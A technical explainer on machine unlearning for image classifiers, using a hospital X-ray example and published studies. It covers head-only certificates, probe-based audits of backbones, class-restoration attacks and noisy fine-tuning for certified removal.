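Suppose the triangle head has collapsed, so that each weight vector equals its class mean, with no constant. On a fracture X-ray, the scores for healthy, collapsed lung and fracture are −0.5, −0.5 and 1. An operator who wants to suppress fractures can reverse the sign of the fracture vector, which changes the scores to −0.5, −0.5 and −1. On a healthy X-ray, the scores become 1, −0.5 and 0.5, so healthy still scores highest. Accuracy is now 0% on fractures and 100% on the other two classes, but the features have not changed.

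*An Illusion of Unlearning?* proves that a common unlearning method moves the head in this direction. The method, NegGrad, lowers the loss on the retained classes while raising it on the class to forget. Suppose the network has K classes with collapsed means μ₁ to μ_K, each of length 1, and the features stay fixed. To forget class k, the head minimises

(average over i ≠ k of ℓᵢ(μᵢ)) − ℓ_k(μ_k) + (λ/2)‖W‖²

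where ℓᵢ(μ) is the loss on features μ when the correct answer is class i. The penalty is essential, because without it the head could increase the loss on class k forever.

At the minimum, the gradient for the class-k weights is zero. Let p be the probability that the head gives class k for an image of class k, and q the probability that it gives class k for an image of a retained class. Then

λw_k = −(1 − p)μ_k − q · (average of the retained means)

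The K means add up to zero, so the average of the retained ones is −μ_k/(K − 1). Everything on the right therefore lies along the line through μ_k:

λw_k = −(1 − p − q/(K − 1)) μ_k

By Proposition 1 of the paper, the weight vector of the forgotten class points directly away from its class mean, while the vectors of the retained classes lean slightly towards that mean. A corollary is that if the head picks the class whose vector makes the smallest angle with the features, it never picks the forgotten class for a training image of that class. The class means themselves are fixed by assumption.

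The corollary doesn't cover the retained classes. A reversed vector gives each of them a positive score, equal to half the vector's length in the triangle and a ninth of it with ten classes. The head classifies a retained class correctly only if that class's own vector gives it a higher score, and the evidence that this happens in practice is experimental.

The proposition also implies that the head itself reveals the forgotten class. If the fracture vector points directly away from the fracture mean, anyone with the weights can reverse its sign and get a working fracture detector without any labelled X-rays. A head certificate would rule out this leak, because a head retrained without fractures would not contain the reversed vector. But the certified head would still use the same backbone, and one labelled X-ray would be enough to find the fracture corner.

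### Unlearning by changing only the last layer

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* tested whether changing the head is enough in practice by running several unlearning methods twice, once on all the network's weights and once on only the last layer. The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and each of the ten classes in turn was the one to forget. The original network was 94% accurate on both the forgotten and retained classes. The table gives accuracy on test images after unlearning.

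| Method | Forgotten class, all weights | Retained classes, all weights | Forgotten class, head only | Retained classes, head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on retained classes | 47.67% | 94.26% | 0.00% | 93.20% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00% | 92.85% | 0.00% | 93.08% |
| Random labels | 0.00% | 92.93% | 0.00% | 93.39% |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 91.37% | 0.00% | 93.12% |
| UNSIR | 0.48% | 91.84% | 0.00% | 94.48% |

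The random-label method gives each image of the forgotten class a random label from the retained classes and continues training. SCRUB trains the network to match the original network's outputs on retained images and diverge from them on forgotten ones. UNSIR uses specially designed noise to impair the network's recognition of the class, then repairs its performance on the other classes.

By these accuracies, changing only the head works at least as well as changing the whole network, and for four of the five methods it also preserves the retained classes better. The contrast is most striking in the first row, where the network still recognises nearly half of the forgotten class after further training of all its layers, but none of it after further training of the head alone, which leaves the features unchanged.

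The pattern mostly holds on harder tasks, with some exceptions. When the task was to forget ten CIFAR-100 classes at once, NegGrad+ kept 70.8% accuracy on the retained classes when applied to all weights and 66.9% when applied to the head alone. A method based on matrix decomposition failed to forget three CIFAR-10 classes either way, leaving accuracy on them at 57% with all weights and 68% with the head alone.

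Even when these methods can change every weight, they seem to work mainly through the head. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* measured how closely each class's weight vector aligned with its class mean. After unlearning, the two were still closely aligned for the retained classes but much less so for the forgotten class. With random labels, accuracy on the forgotten class fell to nearly zero within the first few training steps, while probes trained on the features still recognised it.

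*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) introduces a head-only method, called head distillation, to test how unlearning is evaluated. The method freezes everything in a ResNet-18 except the last linear layer, which holds about 5,000 of the network's 11 million weights. It then trains this layer to copy the original network's outputs, but with the forgotten class's score set to minus infinity, so that the probabilities of the other nine classes sum to 100%. Deleting the class's column from the head would match this target exactly, so head distillation is a slower way of doing what the radiologists did to the fracture column.

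Jeon and colleagues compared head distillation with five published unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, with one class to forget. All six reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. To compare them further, Jeon and colleagues used two popular tests of how closely an unlearned network resembles one retrained from scratch:

- **Membership inference.** A method does well if the attack gives nearly the same result on its network as on the retrained one. Head distillation came first.
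- **Output divergence.** This test compares the networks' output probabilities directly. Head distillation came second.

Head distillation took 6.2 seconds and was roughly 30 to 60 times faster than the other methods. Retraining the network took more than two and a half hours.

Both tests correctly show that the outputs resemble those of a retrained network. But the features are identical to the original network's, so a new head trained on them could recognise the forgotten class as well as before. Jeon and colleagues conclude that tests of unlearning need to measure the network's internal representations, and propose their own measure, the information difference index.

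None of the methods in these experiments comes with a certificate. A hospital that deletes a class from a certified head has the advantage of a proof about the head. But the deletion leaves the backbone φ unchanged, as head distillation does, so φ still encodes whatever it encoded before.

### What "feature" means in certified feature unlearning

Certified methods exist for removing "features", and the privacy officer might reasonably think she needs one. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem that sensitive information is often spread over many training examples. A celebrity's leaked home address, for instance, may appear in thousands of posts. Deleting every post would throw away a lot of harmless text, so the method deletes or corrects only the sensitive part of each one.

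Their data form a table with one row per example and one column per feature. In their notation, x[j] is the j-th feature of an example x, meaning the entry in column j. Four tests of the certified method used logistic models on tables of this kind:

| Data | Rows | Columns | What they removed or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails (spam filter) | 33,716 | 4,902 | Columns for personal names |
| Android apps (malware detector) | 49,226 | 2,081 | Columns for web addresses |
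| Census records (income) | 48,842 | 81 | Marital status, sex and race of some people |
| Diabetes records | 768 | 8 | Age, body mass index and sex of some people |

To remove a column, the operator first sets all its entries to zero. In a linear model, a column of zeros adds nothing to any score, so training with it gives the same predictions as training without it. The operator then updates the weights with a step much like the Newton step of Guo and colleagues:

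w⁻ = w* − H⁻¹(Σ∇ℓ(z̃) − Σ∇ℓ(z))

Here z is the original rows and z̃ the corrected ones. The step subtracts the slope of the original rows and adds the slope of the corrected ones. As before, random noise added at training hides the remaining error. The bound on that error grows with the square of the number of changed rows, so the certificate becomes harder to maintain when a column affects much of the data. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, accuracy stayed close to that of a retrained model for up to about 60 changed features. On the malware data, an update took 0.63 seconds and retraining took 6.82.

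The certificate compares the updated model with one trained on the corrected table. If an operator removes the sex column from the census data, the updated model is nearly indistinguishable from one trained without it. But the table also records whether someone is a husband or a wife, so both models can still infer most married people's sex and use it to predict their income.

On a frozen backbone, "column" could mean two things. One is part of the input, such as the pixels in one corner of an X-ray. If the hospital finds that its scanner printed patients' names there, it can black out the corner, recompute the features and correct the head. With a ridge head the correction is exact, because the hospital subtracts the old features and adds the new ones. This is a good use of the method, but it removes printed names from the training data and does not change the backbone's ability to recognise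 sex.

A column could also be one of the backbone's 768 outputs. The hospital could certify that its head doesn't use output 412, for example. But nothing requires a network to encode sex in a single output. If hundreds of outputs are slightly different for men, a probe can add up the small differences, and removing one output barely affects the total. Even if output 412 held all the information about sex, the certificate would cover only the hospital's head, and the backbone would still compute that output for anyone who ran it.

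The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) likewise concludes that the method suits only tabular data and offers no effective solution for image features. Warnecke and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Their certificates require a strongly convex loss, which a deep network doesn't have. They did test the method on CIFAR-10 images without a certificate, updating only the network's final layers to correct labels that an attacker had swapped, such as "cat" for "truck".

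### Whether the certificate was ever meant to cover concepts

Researchers who prove head certificates could fairly object that they never promised anything about concepts. Tavory and colleagues write that "exactness is defined relative to the information named by the request". Their method can exactly remove the influence of a withdrawn label while the unlabelled input still shapes the bins into which the method sorts its data. This counts as exact deletion because the request named only the label. Similarly, the patient's request named her X-ray, and the hospital's certificate satisfies that request completely.

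The objection is right, and certified removal of the patient's data must not remove concepts. Suppose a procedure deleted her X-ray and also made the head unable to recognise collapsed lungs. A head retrained on the other patients' X-rays would still recognise them, so the two heads would be easy to tell apart, and the procedure would fail certification for removing too much.

The certificate limits only what someone can learn because the hospital trained its head on the deleted X-ray. It does not cover concepts such as the patient's sex or probable diagnosis. Someone who has a copy of the X-ray can still run it through the backbone and learn both, as they could with the retrained reference. Some of the field's language can be misread on this point. Guo and colleagues describe their guarantee as meaning that "an adversary cannot extract information about training data that was removed", which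 out of context could seem to cover everything the X-ray shows.

Class unlearning makes the confusion even easier, because a request to delete every example of a class sounds like a request to remove the concept. After deleting all its fracture X-rays, the hospital can truthfully say that its head is the one it would have trained on this backbone without them. If it tells the radiologists that the model no longer contains information about what fractures look like, anyone with the backbone and one labelled X-ray may be able to show that the claim is false.

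## Testing what a backbone retains

The privacy officer can find out whether the stored features reveal a patient's sex by training a probe on them, in five steps:

1. Define the concept and collect X-rays labelled for it, some for training and some for testing. All of one patient's X-rays go on the same side of the split, because otherwise the probe could score well by recognising people.
2. Choose which layers of the backbone to test.
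3. Train a probe on the frozen features of each layer and measure its accuracy on the test X-rays.
4. Repeat the measurement on a baseline, such as an untrained network of the same design.
5. Report the difference from the baseline, the number of labels, and how much the result varied between runs.

Which layers to test depends on which ones outsiders can access. If they can get only the stored features, which come from the last layer, testing that layer is enough. Anyone who can download the backbone can also read its earlier layers, so those need testing too. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, tested an X-ray network at three depths after an attempt to make it forget one class. A probe for that class was 77% accurate after the first block of layers, 90% after the second and 95% just before the classifier. Accuracy doesn't always rise with depth. In a CIFAR-100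 network never trained on the probed class, it peaked at 79% in the middle and fell to 74% at the end.

### Probe accuracy and nearest class mean

Linear probe accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly. The probe uses weighted sums of the features, so its accuracy doesn't reflect information that only a non-linear rule could extract.

Papers report probe accuracy in two ways that are not comparable. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* trains a probe to distinguish all ten CIFAR-10 classes and reports its accuracy on images of the forgotten class, where guessing would score 10%. A probe can score higher by predicting the forgotten class too often, so its accuracy on the other classes should also be reported. Yu and colleagues train a probe to detect whether an image belongs to the forgotten class, and measure its accuracy on all images. If half the images belong to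 that class, guessing scores 50%. If only a tenth do, a probe that has learned nothing can score 90% by always answering no.

The nearest-class-mean test uses the rule from the triangle example. It assigns each new image to the class whose average features are closest to the image's own. This works well when each class forms a compact cluster.

A nearest-mean classifier can miss information that a probe would find. Suppose one feature measures an X-ray's brightness, and another measures the same brightness plus 1 if the patient is a man. A probe can subtract the first from the second and read off the sex without error. The class means differ only by that 1, so if brightness varies by 10 or 20 between X-rays, choosing the nearest mean will be little better than guessing.

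### Measures that compare two networks

The information difference index (IDI) of Jeon and colleagues places an unlearned network on a scale between the original and a network retrained without the class. Let Y be 1 for images of the forgotten class and 0 for all others. The mutual information I_ℓ is the number of bits by which the features of layer ℓ reduce the uncertainty about Y. Summing over layers,

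IDI = Σ (I_ℓ[unlearned] − I_ℓ[retrained]) / Σ (I_ℓ[original] − I_ℓ[retrained])

If a tenth of the images belong to the class, Y has an entropy of 0.47 bits. Suppose a single layer contains 0.45 bits of information about Y in the original network, 0.35 in the retrained one and 0.41 in the unlearned one. The index is then (0.41 − 0.35)/(0.45 − 0.35), or 0.6. An unchanged backbone scores exactly 1 because the numerator and denominator are equal. Head distillation therefore scores 1, as does any deletion the hospital makes only in the model's head.

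To estimate I_ℓ, Jeon and colleagues freeze the network up to layer ℓ, reset the layers above it and train them to separate the forgotten class from the rest. The index can therefore detect non-linear encodings that a linear probe would miss. On CIFAR-10, training with random labels scored 0.83. SalUn, which does the same but updates only the weights most relevant to the class, scored 0.94. SCRUB scored −0.06 on CIFAR-10, slightly below the retrained network, but 0.52 on ImageNet, so a good result on one dataset may not carry over to another.

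A low index can also mean that unlearning has damaged the whole network. One method retrained the last ten layers of an ImageNet network and scored −0.05, but its accuracy on the retained training images fell to 72%, compared with 89% for full retraining. The index is slow to compute, taking 40 to 50 minutes for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 unless the auditor uses less data. It also requires a retrained network, though Jeon and colleagues show that another unlearned network can replace it. The ranking of methods stays the same, but a score of zero no longer means that the network resembles a retrained one. With one substitute, a method's score on CIFAR-100 moved from 0.06 to −0.25.

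Centered kernel alignment (CKA) needs no labels. The auditor runs the same images through two networks, subtracts each feature's average, and puts the results in matrices X and Y with one row per image. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two sets of features are the same up to rotation and overall scale, and 0 if no feature of one network correlates with any feature of the other.

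In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) used CKA to test nine methods meant to remove 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from trained networks. Every method left the features more similar to the original network's than to the retrained network's. But the original and retrained networks were already about 88% similar, probably because the remaining 900 classes included close substitutes for the missing ones. On photographs of household and office objects, similarity to the retrained network was 89.8% for the original network and 91.6% for the best method. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a harder test, in which the forgotten classes are the ones most similar to the images used for testing.

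CKA is a poor way to tell whether a backbone retains a particular concept. Suppose a backbone has 768 uncorrelated features of equal variance, and only one contains any information about sex. Setting that feature to zero removes the concept completely, yet the CKA between the old and new features is √(767/768), or 0.9993.

The forgetting gap compares probe accuracies:

gap = probe accuracy on the unlearned network − probe accuracy on the retrained network

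It is the central measure of Mirage, an auditing framework that Yu and colleagues developed for vertical federated learning. In this setting, several organisations each hold part of every input and send features to the one that holds the labels, so other parties see the features directly. The table shows their results for forgetting one class of COVID-19 chest X-rays.

| Method | Accuracy on retained classes | Accuracy on forgotten class | Probe accuracy | Gap (points) | CKA with original |
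|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 92.8% | 0% | 79.2% | – | 0.981 |
| Fine-tuning on retained classes | 92.0% | 91.8% | 96.2% | +17.0 | 0.998 |
| Boundary Unlearning | 77.9% | 0% | 94.7% | +15.4 | 0.957 |
| Method designed for this setting | 34.3% | 0% | 69.9% | −9.4 | 0.841 |

Fine-tuning has the largest gap, but the network's outputs also show that it still recognises the class. Boundary Unlearning, which shifts the classifier's decision boundaries, is the case an output test would miss. The network never predicts the class, but a probe still finds it far more easily than in the retrained network. Running the method for 20 rounds of training instead of one left the gap at about 16 points and cut accuracy on the retained classes from 89% to 68%. The last method's negative gap reflects general damage, since the method also ruined accuracy on the retained classes.

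An auditor who relied on the CKA column would have drawn the wrong conclusion. By that measure, Boundary Unlearning moved the features further from the original than retraining did, even though its features contain more information about the forgotten class than the retrained ones.

### Networks that never saw the class

The 79% in the first row of that table comes from a network trained without any images of the forgotten class. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* found the same result on photographs. It tested all ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn, plus five classes each from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class reduction of ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy on test images of the forgotten class. The probes and class means used the full training set, including that class.

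| Network | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-10, nearest mean | CIFAR-100, probe | CIFAR-100, nearest mean | Tiny-ImageNet, probe | Tiny-ImageNet, nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 77.4% | 47.1% | 85.2% | 70.4% | 46.4% | 71.2% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 80.3% | 79.0% | 87.2% | 58.0% | 69.2% |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1% | 52.0% | 67.2% | 41.4% | 58.0% | 37.6% |

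The retrained network's own head scores 0% on the missing class because it was never trained to predict that class. A new classifier trained on the network's features still performs well, because features learned from cats, deer and horses also help represent dogs. Hospitals use frozen backbones because their features transfer to new tasks in this way.

On CIFAR-100, the network retrained without the class does better than the original, by 85% to 75%. The averages cover only five classes with 100 test images each, and the original's accuracy varied between classes with a standard deviation of 12 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Part of the difference may come from how the probe was trained. A network usually fits its training images more tightly than new ones. The retrained network was trained on the retained classes' training images but not on the forgotten class's images,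 so a probe could learn to assign any image the network wasn't trained on to the forgotten class. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this, since accuracy on the retained classes was 94.7% with the retrained network's own head and 90.5% with the probe. An auditor can avoid the problem by training the probe on images that weren't used to train the backbone.

### Why one experiment gives 77% and another 41%

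Jeon and colleagues ran what looks like the same test and got a very different result. They also retrained a ResNet-18 without one CIFAR-10 class, froze its features and trained a new head on all ten classes. The head recognised at most 41% of the missing class's test images, compared with 77% in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*. On several unlearned networks, including those produced by SalUn and random labels, the new head scored over 82%.

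The biggest difference between the experiments is the number of labels. The 77% probe was trained on 5,000 images of the missing class. The new head in Jeon et al. was trained on a random 2% of the training data, which contains about 100 images of that class. ResNet-18 has 512 features, and 100 examples allow only a rough estimate of which combination of them identifies the class.

The nearest-mean results support this explanation. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reports only 47% for the nearest mean on its retrained CIFAR-10 networks, even with all 5,000 images. Jeon and colleagues plotted their retrained network's features and saw the missing class scattered across several clusters. A probe with thousands of labels can find a direction that separates a scattered class from the others, but a cruder rule or a small sample often can't. After unlearning with random labels, the class still forms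 a fairly compact cluster, so every method finds it. The full probe gets 92%, the nearest mean 80%, and the head trained on 2% of the data over 82%.

Other differences probably matter less. Jeon and colleagues forgot a single class, whereas the 77% is an average over ten, but those ten results had a standard deviation of only 4.6 points, so an unusual class could hardly explain a difference of 36 points. Jeon and colleagues also trained their networks with a larger learning rate and probably for longer, which may have tightened the clusters of the retained classes and left less structure for a class outside them. Settling the matter would require varying only the number of labels on the same networks.

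The test's design strongly affects how bad an unlearning method looks. With the full training set, random labels leave the class 15 points easier to recognise than retraining does, and with 2% of the data the gap is more than 40 points. The privacy officer should therefore train her probe with different numbers of labels, such as 10, 100 and 1,000 per sex. The results with fewer labels show how easily someone with few labelled X-rays could exploit the features, and the result with the most labels gives a better idea of how much the features reveal in total.

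### Choosing the baseline

A probe's accuracy is evidence that deleted data left a trace only if it exceeds the accuracy of a probe on a network retrained without that data. If someone deletes all the dog photographs from a training set and a probe then recognises 77% of dogs, a probe on a network that never saw a dog might have done just as well.

Matching the retrained network also does not prove that the concept is absent. An unlearning method could reach an IDI of 0 and a forgetting gap of 0 on CIFAR-10 and still leave features that let a probe recognise three quarters of the forgotten class's images. This would be a good result if the goal was to remove the influence of the photographs, but a failure if the goal was to make the network unable to recognise the class.

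An untrained network helps to show how much of the information comes from other data. Jeon and colleagues measured an IDI of −1.28 for one on CIFAR-10, on the scale where the retrained network scores 0 and the original 1. Training on all ten classes therefore raised the score by 2.28, and training on only the nine classes that were kept raised it by 1.28. By this measure, 56% of what the network learned about the removed class could be learned from the other nine. On CIFAR-100, where the untrained network scored −2.96, the share was 75%.

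The right baseline depends on what the auditor wants to know:

| Question | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Can someone read the concept from the features? | Guessing |
| Did training make the concept easier to read? | An untrained network of the same design |
| Did the deleted data leave a trace in the backbone? | A network retrained without them |

The privacy officer is asking the question in the first row, so she should compare her probe with guessing. She could not compare it with a retrained network, because no collection of chest X-rays leaves out the patients' sex. If the probe is right 90% of the time on equal numbers of men and women, the features reveal sex, regardless of what a different backbone's features would reveal.

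The radiologists' request to remove fractures is similar if they want the backbone to be unable to recognise fractures. The question in the last row arises when the backbone may have been trained on a patient's own data, and a probe is not the right test for answering it.

### Classes and single examples

Yu and colleagues report probe accuracy above 96% on several datasets when the methods had to forget a whole class. These datasets include handwritten digits and the COVID-19 X-rays, although on the X-rays the probes scored that high only for methods that had failed to forget the class. Yu and colleagues also had each method forget a random 5% or 10% of the training examples. The probes then scored about 50%, the same as guessing, on all seven datasets and for every method, including retraining.

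Their geometric explanation is that a class shapes the whole feature space because the network learns to group its members together and separate them from other classes. Randomly chosen examples aren't grouped this way, so no single direction separates them from the rest.

A probe that tries to separate deleted examples from retained ones would score 50% after either perfect deletion or no deletion, so that score does not show that the single examples left no trace. A network that had forgotten nothing would have trained on both groups, and the examples were split at random, so the probe could do no better than chance.

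There is some evidence that traces of single examples persist. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) describes work in which Siddiqui and colleagues reversed the unlearning of individual examples in image classifiers by training them further on the retained data alone. The recovered information must therefore have come from what was left in the network or from the retained data.

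CKA has the same limitation, because, as Kim and colleagues point out, removing one example is unlikely to change the overall arrangement of the features enough to measure. For single examples, Yu and colleagues suggest membership inference or methods that estimate how much an example influenced the model. But for whole classes, *An Illusion of Unlearning?* and Kim and colleagues both consider membership inference unsuitable, because the question is whether the network can still recognise the class, including in images it never trained on.

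### Restoring a forgotten class

Some tests try to make the network itself recognise the class it was meant to forget. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied such a test to twelve unlearning methods. They used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, with birds as the class to forget.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on one of the network's layers. It rewrites the layer's activity as a combination of many features, only 16 of which are active at a time.
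2. Pick the 20 features that best indicate a bird, meaning that they are active on most birds and on little else.
3. Run a bird photograph through both the original and the unlearned network, and change each of these features in the unlearned one from h_u to h_u + α(h_o − h_u), where h_o is its value in the original.
4. Pass the result through the remaining layers and see whether the network answers "bird".

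Switching off the selected features in the original network lowered its accuracy on birds by at least 95 points and barely affected the other classes.

After unlearning with random labels, the network recognised no birds, but after restoration at any of three layers it recognised all of them. Jang and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained network without any bird photographs. The pretraining data could still influence this network, which is the same problem the hospital has with a downloaded backbone. This network recognised no birds either, and restoration raised its accuracy on them to between 95.7% and 99.6%. Jang and colleagues conclude that knowledge of birds had survived from pretraining.

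The conclusion is plausible, but the test is weak evidence for it. The restored values come from the original network, which had learned from bird photographs. With α = 1, the procedure would copy those values. Jang and colleagues set α to 10, which adds ten times the difference between the two networks' values. A high score therefore shows that the later layers still turn a strong bird signal into the answer "bird". It doesn't show whether the unlearned network produces such a signal on its own, which a probe on its features would test more directly.

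The test can also miss retained information. The method EU-K stayed at 0% at every layer, which Jang and colleagues count as true deletion. EU-K resets the last few layers, retrains them without the class and freezes the earlier ones. The new layers may be unable to use a bird signal, but the frozen ones still compute what they did before. For a version of EU-K that retrains five layers, Jeon and colleagues measured an IDI of 0.53 on CIFAR-10, about halfway between the retrained network and the original.

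Dehghani and colleagues restore an unlearned class without the original network or any real images. Their attacker has the unlearned network's weights and knows which class was removed.

1. Draw random vectors in the feature space and let the head classify them.
2. For each retained class, keep the vectors that the head assigns to it most confidently, with that label.
3. Also keep the vectors that the head assigns to it least confidently, and label them as the forgotten class.
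4. Retrain only the head on these vectors, then test it on real images.

The uncertain vectors lie near the boundaries between retained classes and need not resemble the forgotten class. The features of real forgotten images often lie there too, since the head tends to classify those images with low confidence. Dehghani and colleagues prove that if the average of the uncertain vectors points in roughly the same direction as the average of the real forgotten features, one training step on the vectors raises the forgotten class's score relative to the others.

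Dehghani and colleagues tested the method on three image datasets and three kinds of network, and substantially reversed several leading unlearning methods. They compared each result with the same attack on a network retrained without the class. Only some methods left the class easier to recover than it was from the retrained network. For the rest, recovery may show only that the features are generally useful. The researchers say that recovering a class does not prove that the network memorised its training images.

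The attack matters to the radiologists because it needs no labelled X-rays. If they suppress the fracture class in the classifier head and publish the model, someone with no fracture images might be able to restore the class.

### How probes mislead

Too few labels can make a probe look better or worse than it should. On 100 test X-rays split equally between men and women, random guessing is 40% to 60% accurate in about 95% of trials. With 768 features, a linear classifier can generally fit any labels on up to 769 training X-rays perfectly, even random labels, so training accuracy doesn't show what the backbone retains. A low test score is not conclusive either. If accuracy is still rising as the privacy officer adds labels, the probe could recover more information with more labels.

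A probe can also be too strong. A large network trained on the X-rays themselves could learn to recognise sex without the backbone's help. A deep network on top of an early layer may therefore measure what the X-rays contain instead of what the backbone has made easy to extract. Running the same probe on an untrained backbone shows how much of the accuracy comes from the probe.

Correlated attributes are harder to rule out. Suppose the hospital X-rays most of its female patients on a newer scanner. A probe for sex could then reach 80% accuracy by detecting which scanner was used. The privacy officer can check for this by testing the probe on X-rays from one scanner at a time. If accuracy falls to 50%, the features reveal the scanner and not the patient's sex. They may still be a privacy problem, because anyone who knows that most female patients use the newer scanner can infer a patient's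 sex from the scanner.

A linear probe can also miss much of a non-linear encoding. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 equally often, and their signs match for men and differ for women. Even the best linear rule is right only 75% of the time, and a probe trained in the usual way may do no better than guessing, because each feature has the same average for both sexes. A small neural network can learn the rule exactly, so a negative result from a linear probe is worth checking with one.

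The choice of probe can also change how two backbones compare. Yu and colleagues repeated their tests with a small neural network as the probe. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 87.1% after Boundary Unlearning and 86.7% after retraining, so the forgetting gap was 0.4 points, compared with 4.8 for the linear probe. Most of the apparent trace on that dataset was a difference in how easily a linear probe could identify the class. On the COVID-19 X-rays, the gap shrank from 17 points to 12.

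## Removing information from the backbone itself

If a probe can detect fractures or a patient's sex from the backbone's features, changing the head won't remove that information. Removing it requires changing the backbone or the features it outputs. Certified methods can delete training images from a whole network, but so far only from networks much smaller than a typical backbone. In tests, other methods make a class harder to detect in the features, but they come with no proof. Linear concept erasure comes with a proof that a concept can't be recovered, but the proof covers only linear probes on a single layer.

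If the backbone is replaced, the hospital also has to run every X-ray in its archive through the new one and rebuild its heads and ledger, because both depend on the old features.

### Noisy fine-tuning

The Newton step is unreliable in a deep network. The loss isn't bowl-shaped, so the curvature can be zero or negative in some directions, and training with and without an X-ray can end in very different places. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, avoid curvature altogether. They continue training on the retain set and add noise as they go, until it hardly matters which network they started from:

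1. Treat all the network's weights as one long vector. If its length exceeds C₀, scale it down to C₀.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss on a batch of retained images. If its length exceeds C₁, scale it down to C₁.
3. Move the weights against this gradient with step size γ, and shrink every weight by a fraction γλ.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds.
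6. Fine-tune on the retain set in the ordinary way, without noise or scaling, to recover accuracy.

The last step can't weaken the certificate, because it uses only the retained data and a network that already meets the guarantee.

A comparison with a second run, which starts from a network trained without the deleted images, shows why the starting point's influence fades. After step 1, the two sets of weights are at most 2C₀ apart. Leaving the noise aside, each round multiplies this gap by 1 − γλ, and differences between the two gradients can then add at most 2γC₁. In one of the CIFAR-10 runs, C₀ was 20, γC₁ was 0.1 and γλ was 0.5, so the gap is at most 40 at the start, 20.2 after one round and 0.44 after ten. The bound never falls below 0.4 because the two networks may keep receiving different gradients, and the noise has to mask the remaining difference. The argument doesn't depend on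 the shape of the loss, so it works for any network.

Without the shrinking in step 3, the noise needed in each round is

σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + γC₁T)² / (ε²T)

Increasing the number of rounds, T, reduces the noise needed per round until T reaches C₀/(γC₁), after which the accumulated gradients outweigh the benefit. For C₀ = 1, γC₁ = 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the best choice is 100 rounds with σ of about 2. Adding all the noise in one round would require a σ of 9.7. The 100 rounds add more noise in total, about 20 per weight, but the training between them may repair the damage.

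The reference model for this certificate differs slightly from the one for the head. Koloskova and colleagues compare their network with a retrained network that has gone through the same noisy rounds. The certificate would therefore hold even if the noise ruined both networks, so it does not guarantee accuracy.

### What the noise costs

Noise of a given σ does more damage in a larger network, because every weight receives some. In the CIFAR-10 run above, σ was about 0.26 and the network had 20,000 weights, so a typical noise vector had length 36, while the gradient could move the weights by at most 0.1. Accuracy fell to almost zero during the noisy rounds. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights, so with the same σ its noise vector would have a length of about 850.

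The table shows how many passes through the retained data the small network needed to reach a given accuracy after deleting a random 10% of CIFAR-10, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

| Accuracy | Retraining | All noise at once | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

An accuracy of 50% is low for CIFAR-10, where a linear head on frozen DINOv2 features gets 98%. Koloskova and colleagues did much better when they froze a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and applied the method only to a three-layer head with about 18,000 weights. The head reached 85% in nine passes, 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, it reached 60% in 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. They say this certifies the whole model because the backbone is public and unchanged, but it is a head certificate and depends in the same way on whose data count as public.

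Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, argue that noisy fine-tuning can't be much faster than retraining. The certificate holds for any two starting points with norm up to C₀, and one of them could be an untrained network. Suppose noisy fine-tuning misses its target accuracy in 1% of runs that start from the trained network. At ε = 1, it then misses the target in at most about 2.7% of runs that start from the untrained one. So if noisy fine-tuning were fast and reliable, it would also be a fast and reliable way to train a network from scratch, and retraining would be just as quick.

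The savings in the table may owe little to the original network, so they don't necessarily contradict this. In the run that Koloskova and colleagues plot, each of 30 rounds halved the weights, which scaled the original values to less than a billionth of their size. They take the quick recovery afterwards as a sign that useful information survived. It seems more likely that the noisy rounds produced weights that are easy to train from, in which case an untrained network would have benefited as much. Running the same procedure from an untrained network would settle the question.

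### Adding the noise block by block

Dolgova and Stich also tried noisy fine-tuning on ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 88% to below 20% and had not recovered after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They made two changes to prevent this.

The first is to divide the space of weights into orthogonal blocks and run the noisy rounds on one block at a time while the others stay fixed. The noise per weight is the same as before, but each round disturbs only one block, so with ten blocks the noise vector in any round is about a third as long. Each block uses part of the total ε, and by the end the procedure has covered all the weights.

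The second change removes the guarantee for untrained starting points, which certified removal doesn't need. Dolgova and Stich estimate the distance between the original and retrained weights instead of assuming it could be 2C₀. They train ten pairs of networks, with and without a portion of the data, using the same initial weights and image order, and take a cautious value from the distances they measure. The certificate depends on that estimate. If the estimate later proves too low, they can recalculate the ε of a finished run, but the guarantee will be weaker than the one the operator first announced.

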